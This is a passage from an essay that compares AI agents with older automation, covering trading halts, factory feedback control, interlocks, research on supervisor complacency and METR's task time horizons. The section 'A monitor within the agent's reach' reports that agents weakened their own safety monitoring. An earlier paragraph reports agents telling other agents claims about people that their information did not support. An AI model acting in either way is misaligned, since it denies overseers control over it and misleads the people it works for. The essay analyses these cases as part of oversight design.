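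Some failures had no counterpart in the E-Mini market. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs as personal assistants, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. A trading algorithm can mislead others only through its orders and prices, while an agent can tell another agent that a user has agreed to something. Paliskara and colleagues did not show that these unsupported claims caused the poor results, and they used a language model to identify the claims without comparing its judgments with people's. Still, the finding supports the view that agents will add new failures to the old ones.

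Clear instructions often closed the gap. Firmer rules about booking urgent patients raised the clinic's Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. An employer can give its own team such rules, but nobody is in a position to instruct, or appoint a leader for, agents that belong to strangers and meet by chance.

### No exchange to stop

The five-second E-Mini halt worked because one company ran the only market for the contract. Share trading was spread across more venues, and Kirilenko and colleagues cite research finding that the exchange-traded funds whose prices fell to stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was most widely spread. The actions of AI agents are more scattered still. The hundred warehouse agents would do their damage through emails, web shops and suppliers' order systems, and no one could suspend all of those at once.

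The companies that run the language models come closest to being able to stop agents during a panic. If most of the agents involved rely on one provider, that provider could slow them down or cut them off. This could also interrupt unrelated work, because the same model may be booking patients at a clinic and testing software at a bank. It would not affect agents built on openly available models, which anyone can run on their own computers.

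Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did with the worst trades of 6 May that same evening, under rules that every member had accepted in advance. No such rule covers an order of 18,000 seals that a supplier has already made and shipped, and nobody can recall an email once it is sent.

An agent built on a language model usually takes seconds for each step, while high-frequency trading systems send orders in milliseconds, so a person watching one agent would often have time to step in. This advantage shrinks when one person watches fifty agents, or when each agent's actions look reasonable and only their combined effect is alarming.

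Of the controls used in trading, pre-trade limits carry over best because they apply to the order, whatever produced it. But they have to cover every route by which a system can act. Knight's account limit failed because the router could send orders without checking it. Similarly, the warehouse agent may have a $500 limit on its purchase form but still be able to email Supplier B a promise to buy $5,000 worth of seals. A trading firm can put one check between its programs and the market, but a company whose agent writes emails, browses the web and runs code needs a check on each of these, and a running total that all the checks share.

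## Industrial automation: what is left for the human supervisor

Factories limited what their machines could do long before trading firms did, and they usually kept a person in the control room to handle whatever the limits missed. Companies now give the people who oversee AI agents much the same job. Research on factories and cockpits shows how the job affects the people who do it, but it applies to agents only as far as a person can supervise an agent the way an operator supervises a machine.

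### Feedback in one equation

The simplest form of feedback control fits on one line:

u = K(r − y)

Here r is the target, y is the measurement, and u is the strength of the action. The gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts to each unit of error.

Suppose Supplier B washes its new seals in a tank of water that should stay at 60°C, in a room at 20°C. The gain is 0.4 kW per degree of error. When the water is at room temperature, the error is 40 degrees, so the heater runs at 16 kW, its maximum. The tank loses 0.1 kW for every degree it is warmer than the room. At 50°C the heater supplies 4 kW and the tank loses 3 kW, so the water keeps warming. At 52°C the heater supplies 3.2 kW and the tank loses the same amount, so the temperature stays there, eight degrees below the target.

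The controller can't close the gap because it produces heat only when there is an error. Raising the gain to 1.9 brings the tank to 58°C, but if the thermometer is slow, the temperature can overshoot and swing. Engineers usually add a second term, which accumulates past errors and keeps raising the heat until the error is gone. In both versions somebody chose the formula and its numbers, and anyone who knows them can calculate what the heater will do for any series of readings.

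### Rules an engineer can check beforehand

Other factory decisions are about whether a machine may act at all. The heater must not run in an empty tank, for example. Engineers used to build such rules out of electrical relays, and Wikipedia's *Automation* dates the first electronic replacements, still hard-wired, to 1958. The programmable logic controller, which followed about a decade later, put the rules into a program that an engineer could change without rewiring the machine. It works in a repeating cycle called a scan:

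1. The controller reads all its inputs and stores their values.
2. It runs the program from top to bottom, using those values.
3. It switches its outputs on or off, then starts again.

The program for the tank turns the heater on only if the start switch is on, water covers the heating element, the lid is closed and nobody has pressed the emergency stop. Four yes-or-no inputs have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so an engineer can list them all and confirm that the heater runs in exactly one. A condition that blocks a dangerous action is called an interlock.

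Real programs are larger. Forty on/off inputs have more than a trillion combinations, and timers and stored values add more. But the rules are explicit, and the same inputs and stored values always give the same outputs, so software can often prove, without trying every case, that the heater never runs in an empty tank. The engineer can also calculate the longest time the controller can take to respond. If a scan takes at most 10 milliseconds and a signal arrives just after the controller reads its inputs, the controller reads the signal in the next scan and responds when that scan ends, at most about 20 milliseconds after the signal arrived.

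Such a proof covers only the program. If the float that detects water in the tank sticks in the "full" position, the heater can run dry while the program follows its rules perfectly, which is one reason for having a person there.

### Grading the machine's share of the work

In the 1950s, popular writers called almost any labour-saving machine "automation", including the forklift and the mechanical cotton picker. According to the encyclopedia article *Automation*, technical writers used the word only for processes with feedback and for "Detroit automation", in which machines pass a part such as an engine block from one to the next and adjust their tools to it.

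In *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* (1957), James Bright denied that any factory was "automatic" and recognised only degrees of automation. A year later he published a scale with 17 levels of mechanisation. Level 1 is the bare hand and level 2 a hand tool. Towards the top, machines correct their own work, either after an operation (level 15) or during it (level 16), and at level 17 they anticipate what will be needed. The tank's controller adjusts the heat as it runs, which puts it at level 16. That leaves only one higher level to distinguish an AI agent from this simple device.

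Most factories combined several levels of automation. The encyclopedia article describes a steel-pipe mill that an earlier author had presented as an automatic factory. The mill was an ingenious combination of fairly ordinary devices, but its crew fell from 20 to 9 while output quadrupled, so each worker produced almost nine times as much. Automation can have large effects on work without reaching a high level at every step.

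Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had a different problem. They were reviewing the remote control of underwater vehicles, where a person and a computer have to share decisions. Later writers usually give their ten levels roughly like this:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
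5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

MYCIN worked at level 4. The warehouse agent is at level 5 if it asks the manager to approve each order, and at level 7 if it places the order and sends a note afterwards. Changing the settings moves it between the two, so the level describes the working arrangement more than the technology.

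A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Frohm's *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing* proposes two separate seven-step scales, one for physical work and one for mental work.

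A rough placing of three machines on the four functions looks like this:

| Function | Tank controller | Autopilot holding an altitude | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: reads one fixed sensor | High: reads a fixed set of instruments | High: selects which files and error logs to open |
| Analysing it | High: one subtraction | High: calculates how far the plane is off its altitude | High: works out a probable cause of the error |
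| Choosing an action | High, but a person set the target and the formula | High for small corrections, but the pilot chose the altitude | High for the steps, but a person stated the goal |
| Carrying it out | Full | Full until the pilot disconnects it | Varies: some users approve each command, others let it run |

The coding agent doesn't stand out on these scales. It may even rank below the water heater on the last function, because many people require it to ask before acting. The scales grade how much of a function the machine performs, not how varied that function is, so a single subtraction and the diagnosis of a software fault both count as automated analysis. The scales are useful for describing a supervisor's duties, but they can't show whether agents are a break with earlier systems, and a high score isn't evidence that they are.

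### The ironies of automation

Engineers may regard operators as slow and unreliable, and try to design plants that run without them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this tends to make the operators' remaining work harder. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, which includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

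Taking over control from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner when the process is already going wrong. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and people acquire it mainly by running the plant. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

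Operators also need time to understand the situation. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act quickly on an alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automated plant is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice if the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

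A good controller can also hide a fault. Suppose the tank's controller has the second term, which removes the error, and the insulation slowly crumbles. As more heat escapes, the controller supplies more, and the thermometer still shows 60°C. The heat loss can rise from 4 kW to 16 kW, the heater's maximum, before the temperature falls. Bainbridge says control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and recommends that the automatic system also look for unusual movements, which here would mean watching the heater's power.

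The hardest problem is checking the machine's decisions. A company installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so no person can check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated those decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that same judgement should be used to check them. Bainbridge calls checking the computer under these conditions "an impossible task".

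Bainbridge suggests several remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't prepare them for faults that nobody has thought of. The plant should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even when a better method exists. These remedies cost money, and the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

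Bainbridge's paper is a short review with few figures of its own, and the studies it covers have mixed results. In one, pilots said that with an autopilot they planned less deeply when conditions outside the plane were abnormal, but more deeply when the plane itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. In another, operators performed worse with a computer aid. They still made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work. Automation can therefore help or hinder a supervisor, depending on which task it takes away.

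### An experiment on complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided what they call the first empirical evidence of how "complacency" about automation affects people's performance. Their participants worked on simulated cockpit tasks and had to catch the faults that an automatic system missed. They did this very well when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was, but poorly when they had other work to do at the same time.

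A later experiment tested whether they had simply been looking elsewhere. The researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the display and divided twelve people into two groups. For six, the automation was 87.5 per cent reliable throughout, failing two times in sixteen. For the other six, its reliability alternated between 87.5 per cent and 56.25 per cent, or seven failures in sixteen. Everybody did four 30-minute sessions over two days, and in the last 20 minutes of the final session the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown.

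The people with steady automation were poor at noticing its failures, unlike those with erratic automation. Putting the task in the middle of the display didn't prevent the problem. There was also no sign that the people who monitored poorly were giving up accuracy on this task to do better on the others.

A laboratory study of twelve people, with no lives at stake, can't show how large the effect would be in a real control room. But the result fits the theory well. People seem to monitor a machine less when it has given them little recent reason to, and this matters only when they are busy with something else, as supervisors usually are.

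The same mechanism could make a better machine produce worse results. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of a coding agent's changes are faulty and a wary reviewer catches nine out of ten of the faults. Out of 1,000 changes, ten bad ones get through. A new version makes faulty changes only 4 per cent of the time, but the reviewer relaxes and catches half of them, so twenty get through. A sufficiently reliable agent would still let fewer faults through, even with nobody checking. Bainbridge advises against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The same concern would apply to a company that planted deliberate errors to keep its reviewers alert.

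### Do the ironies hold for agents?

The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them. The resemblance is obvious, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement. Data on careless use of agents would test the comparison most directly, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody has yet collected it. Until then, the best approach is to check, for each irony, whether the conditions behind it still exist.

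The first one, about leftover tasks, applies almost unchanged. If the warehouse agent handles every routine order, it contacts the buyer only when something unusual happens, such as both known suppliers closing in the same week. By then the buyer may not have spoken to a supplier for a year. A firm that follows the logic Pasquinelli describes would already have replaced the buyer with somebody cheaper who never had the contacts or the judgement.

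The shortage of time is less serious with agents. A proposed change to a program can usually wait a day for review, while an aircraft can't stop in the air for the pilot to catch up. Bainbridge concludes that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Many agents' jobs allow that time, unless the company gives each reviewer too much to approve.

A control-room operator has to stay alert while almost nothing happens on the display, whereas the supervisor of a cautious agent may receive a request for permission every minute. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so the supervisor could easily start approving them as automatically as an operator copies numbers into a log. In a single morning, Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails from ordinary software about a real fault. An agent would probably get more attention for each request if it asked less often, and only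 about actions that could do serious damage or are hard to undo.

People may also defer to a machine because they assume competent designers built it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2016 study of emergencies in which people followed robots into further danger for that reason. An agent that explains its plan in fluent English could well encourage the same assumption, although this is a guess.

Checking an AI agent's decisions is easier in some ways than checking a control-room computer's, and harder in others. A reviewer can run software tests without knowing how the agent arrived at its code, and can easily compare a supplier's quote with last year's price. The computers Bainbridge was worried about decided by fully specified rules, so an engineer with enough time could work through the rules and find the error. The reviewer of a language model's decision has no such rules to work through. When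 the quality of the work shows only later, as with the design of a large program, the reviewer may have to think the whole problem through again. The reviewer would then be in the same position as the operators who made every decision themselves and got slower because they also had a computer to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a GitHub study in which the amount of code grew much faster than the number of releases. This result is consistent with a bottleneck in human review, but it doesn't show that one exists.

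Loss of practice is the hardest irony to judge by argument alone. A programmer who approves an agent's code gets better practice than an operator watching a steady dial, because the programmer still reads code all day. But reading a solution exercises different skills from finding one. A fair test would measure how well programmers work without agents, both before and after a year of using them, and compare the results with those of programmers who never used one.

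Even a clear decline in skill might not matter. It isn't a problem that crane operators can't lift steel beams by hand, because no one will ask them to. Losing a skill is dangerous when the person has to take over if the automation fails, as a pilot does, or needs the skill to recognise a bad result. Most people who review agents' work probably need their skills for the second reason. For example, someone who has never had to find a supplier may not recognise a convincing fake.

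Evidence from factories is still limited. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts traditional automation, which relies on fixed rules, with language-model agents that could reschedule production or adjust a process as conditions change, but it describes practical uses of such agents as being at an early stage. The working examples it cites are more modest. An assistant for semiconductor plants retrieves data and writes reports, another system answers questions about the state of machine tools, and a third diagnoses defects in ceramic tiles and proposes remedies. All three mainly acquire and analyse information, the first two of the four functions. A logic controller or a person still does most of the acting, so the supervisors of these systems haven't yet become machine-minders in Bainbridge's sense.

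### Actions nobody can list

So far, the job of supervising an agent differs from older supervisory work only in some details. One possible real difference is that an agent interprets its instructions. The tank's program has one output and 16 combinations of inputs, so an engineer can list every case. A coding agent can choose from an unlimited number of computer commands and run them in any order, and its choice depends on how the model interprets an instruction like "clean up the old files".

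Factories worked hard to avoid needing interpretation. The encyclopedia article *Automation* notes that automatic production requires raw materials of uniform quality, because a worker can adjust a tool for an unusually hard piece of steel more easily than a machine can. Manufacturers standardised their parts and measured everything precisely so that the machine would never meet a case its designers hadn't planned for. Companies buy agents largely to avoid having to standardise in this way. The warehouse agent is useful because suppliers' emails vary, which is also why its possible actions can't all be listed in advance.

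Companies supervise human employees without listing everything they might do, and an engineer might argue that AI agents can be supervised the same way. If the best model for overseeing an agent is a manager with a new employee, then the methods that made industrial machines safe are no longer enough, because they rely on knowing the machines' behaviour in advance.

### A monitor within the agent's reach

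The other possible break with earlier automation is that an agent can interfere with its own supervision. The tank's controller masked the crumbling insulation only by doing its job well, and it couldn't alter the alarm. An agent that edits software can sometimes edit the software that monitors it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour.

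An agent that can switch off its own monitor poses an engineering problem even if it has no motive to do so. Safety calculations often assume that two parts of a system are unlikely to fail together. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of 1,000, and its monitor independently fails one time in 100, an undetected mistake should happen about once in 100,000 jobs. But if one misreading of an instruction leads the agent both to make the mistake and to switch off the monitor, the two failures are no longer independent, and undetected mistakes could be up to a hundred times as common.

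The best reply comes from the interlock, a switch on the lid of the tank that can cut the heater's power directly, whatever the program has calculated. Access limits can constrain an agent in the same way. If the agent's account has no permission to change the monitor, the agent can't change it, however it interprets its instructions. The designer has to decide what must not happen, but doesn't have to predict what the agent will try. Nobody could list everything a person might do either, and Bainbridge recommends much the same approach for catching human errors. Except where people must follow a specific sequence, she recommends checking the effects of their actions, because such checks assume nothing about the strategy behind them.

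This reply seems right for any harm that someone can name in advance and put behind a control the agent can't override, such as spending above a limit, deleting a customer database or altering the monitor. It makes the agent's ability to interfere with its own supervision look more like a wiring mistake than a new law of automation, as if a factory had let the heater's program control the lid switch. Stopping the agent also usually does little harm, unlike using a kill switch in a market.

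The reply is weaker when harm can come from the same kind of action the job requires. The lid switch can be simple because opening the lid is never part of heating the water. But an agent that buys seals has to choose suppliers and send emails, and no permission setting separates a sensible email from one that commits the warehouse to a bad contract. If the company banned all email, the agent couldn't do the buyer's job. For these actions, the company still needs a person who reads each email before it goes out and has bought enough seals to recognize a bad contract.

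## Whether the record of capability shows a jump

An engineer can't list everything an agent might do, because it will attempt almost any job someone describes to it. This range is the most obvious difference between agents and older machines. The best-known graphs of AI progress measure only how hard a task a model can finish. They show very fast progress that has sped up, but no single jump large enough to count as a break.

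### One program, many jobs

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent run a spacecraft, Deep Space 1, more than 60 million miles from Earth. Controllers normally sent probes long lists of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the engine for a certain period or taking pictures for navigation. A planner turned the goals into a schedule that respected limits such as the power supply, and an executive carried it out. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the craft's valves, switches and other parts to identify failures and look for ways around them.

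NASA tested Remote Agent with simulated faults. It reactivated a failed electronics unit, ignored a sensor that was sending false readings, and switched to a way of steering that didn't need a stuck thruster. It also ran into a real fault when two processes in its executive each waited for the other, so it didn't turn the engine off as planned. The team stopped the experiment and completed it a few days later with a shorter plan.

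Nobody had written those schedules in advance, so some older machines could do more than follow scripts. But engineers had built Remote Agent's models by hand for this one spacecraft. It could not represent a request for rubber seals, and a probe with different valves would have needed new models.

Robotic process automation, which many companies adopted in the 2010s, handled a wider range of tasks but did no planning. A software "robot" operates other programs through their screens, clicking and typing as a clerk would, so the same product can process invoices at one firm and payroll at another. A developer has to set out the steps for each job. In the warehouse, the robot would copy the stock count from the database and type an order into Supplier A's web form. If Supplier A redesigned the form, the robot might stop or type the quantity into the wrong box.

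The warehouse agent makes a plan from a goal, as Remote Agent did, and can work across unrelated office programs, as the software robot could. The manager supplies only a sentence. METR gives the same agent more than 200 tasks from about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, without anyone rewriting the model between tasks. METR says the people who attempt the tasks for comparison generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent.

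Range is a fair criterion because AI researchers wanted it long before they had it. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), John McCarthy wrote that AI programs' lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and still was. But nobody kept a yearly count of how many unrelated jobs one program could do, so the evidence for a break in range consists of comparisons like this one rather than a curve that could show a jump.

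### What an agent still needs

An agent that needs no reprogramming may still need a lot of preparation. Before METR tests a model, its staff try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks and some tasks need repairs.

The surrounding software can also affect the result. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, two of five models did significantly better on the same tasks with METR's old testing system than with its new one. One of them, GPT-4o from 2024, could complete 9.2-minute tasks half the time with the old system and 6.0-minute tasks half the time with the new one.

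Unlike most work, METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Real jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge that nobody has written down, so METR compares an agent to a new hire or a freelancer. A warehouse manager might have to tell the agent what the previous buyer already knew, that Supplier C always promises delivery in a week but takes three.

Agents do worse when a task requires judgement. In its November 2026 tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

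### How METR measures the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon as a way to express an AI model's ability in human terms. The measurement has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable time, somebody estimates one.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
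3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the curve predicts success on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

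A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Thirteen months early

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, reaching about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

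AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early a result arrived, and requires ten years for a substantial one. In these figures, going from 1 hour to 27 takes log₂ 27 = 4.75 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would have taken 33 months, but it took about 20. The result therefore arrived about 13 months early, far short of ten years.

Even this calculation overstates the jump, because it treats 20 months of new models as a single leap, while the test is meant to compare each record with the one before it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of the bigger single steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. At the old pace, that increase would have taken about six months longer. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but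 even 66 hours would have been only about two years ahead of the old pace.

The ten-year threshold is very hard to reach on a trend this fast. To be ten years ahead of it in November 2026, models would have needed a horizon of about a million hours, or roughly five centuries of full-time work. At the old pace, the horizon would have been about seven hours by then, and the best models handled tasks nearly four times as long. That lead counts as only 13 months, but it is a big difference for anyone deciding what to delegate to an agent.

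The size of the jump also depends on which years are used to measure the earlier pace. Every row in the table below uses the same 4.75 doublings and 20 months.

| Trend used as the old pace | Doubling time | Time needed for 4.75 doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 33 months | 13 months early |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 26 months | 6 months early |
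| Models since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 20 months | On time |
| Models since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 14 months | 6 months late |

The last three trends include models from 2025, so they partly reflect the period they are supposed to predict. Still, the table suggests that much of the speed-up began before March 2025. Anyone who had noticed it by then would have found the 27 hours much less surprising.

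### How firm the figures are

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks can change a model's horizon a lot. When METR revised its set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The one-hour starting figure, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is also uncertain, with a METR range of 32 to 106 minutes. Depending on the true value within that range, the 27-hour figure came about 7 to 20 months early.

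The length of the longest tasks is the hardest to measure. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In a review of its own assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that about 80 per cent of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length.

Better results can also lower a model's measured horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, so it drops to 50 per cent at a longer task length, which makes the horizon longer.

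The pace of progress is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out of the 13-month sum, but one that grows with task length doesn't. For example, if METR's harder tasks attracted more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

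Critics also doubt that the horizons carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation itself or from real tasks that nobody could have completed. But a gap this size is a good reason not to read a horizon of "27 hours" as three days of an employee's ordinary work.

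The series' most serious limitation for a comparison with older machines is that it begins in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. MYCIN and XCON couldn't have attempted any of METR's tasks. A program that fails every task has no horizon, since its curve never reaches 50 per cent, so the gap between it and later systems can't be measured in doublings. The graph can therefore show whether language models have improved smoothly, but not how far the first useful ones were from expert systems.

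### A steeper slope

A change in a trend's level means that one new machine is far ahead of the last, and progress then continues at the old pace. A change in slope means that progress speeds up without any single machine standing out. METR's series looks mostly like a change in slope, as book production did after the printing press.

The clearest recent example is a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any further training. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a body of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model has a loss of zero.

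In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this loss since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI developers use it as a shared measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and by about 17 per cent a year after it.

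At the later pace, nine months bring as much progress as more than five years did at the earlier pace. Adding up all the models since February, as in the sum for the time horizon, already puts the loss about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend, and it would be ten years ahead by late 2027. A change in slope can therefore produce a very large lead even if no single model makes a jump.

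But the earlier pace may be a poor baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the delayed research then produced results all at once. If so, much of the bend is catching up, which AI Impacts' test deliberately excludes. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the measurement.

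Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks the curve also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

Techkoll reports no matching break in early 2026 in two indices of what finished models can do, each of which combines many test results into one number. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing out longer answers, which shows up in the indices but not in the loss. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier years, when OpenAI's models improved a great deal even though their loss was nearly flat.

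Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up in 2024 on three of four capability measures, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. These models learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth measure, in which models get no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The group suggests that recent training may not have focused on that kind of task.

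Different companies also sped up at different times. The forum writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. If so, the later speedup could be explained by the same training method reaching a second company, without AI agents having sped up research. dprkay (2026) finds in *dprkay's Shortform* that Anthropic's results fit both a jump in level when its larger Mythos models arrived and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterward. Both writers' analyses are informal readings of sparse data, and METR's own assessment rules out only a jump with no change in slope.

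Whether there is a bend at all depends partly on the curve one expects. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the time horizons and finds that all four match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. If the true curve was always getting steeper, as in the growth of British warships, the recent speed-up simply continues that curve.

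Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a new model was a large or small improvement. Hours of human work are a reasonable substitute, but it isn't obvious that going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from 20 hours to 40.

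### How small gains can look sudden

Steady improvement can look sudden when only a perfect result counts, as with the ten-field purchase form. Suppose the warehouse agent needs 20 steps to replace a supplier, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the order. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 82 per cent of the time.

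The same arithmetic affects the time horizon. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has about an even chance of finishing a job of six or seven steps. At 99 per cent, the job can be 69 steps long for the same chance of success, and at 99.9 per cent about 690. Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the job can be about ten times as long. A steady percentage fall in errors would therefore make the horizon grow exponentially, even if the agent gained no new ability.

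Real agents don't follow this model exactly. If errors were equally likely at every step, the length of task that an agent could complete 80 per cent of the time would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was only about a tenth, a little over one hour compared with 12. So the agent failed more short tasks, and completed more long ones, than the model predicts. The model also doesn't account for agents' ability to notice and correct their mistakes.

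A sudden rise in the horizon itself could also be misleading. Cotra points out that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job, but they routinely divide a year-long project into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might complete projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the pieces. A modest improvement in agents could then raise the measured horizon from weeks to years. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months.

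### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about language models before agents were common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted such an ability. For example, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but the model with 13 billion weights scored sharply higher.

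Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created many of these jumps. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one that gave credit only for an exactly correct answer and one that gave credit only for ranking the right option first. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. The researchers also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsher scoring method.

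Small tests also made gradual progress look like a jump. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums, so it looks the same as a model that can't add at all. Larger tests make the early progress visible.

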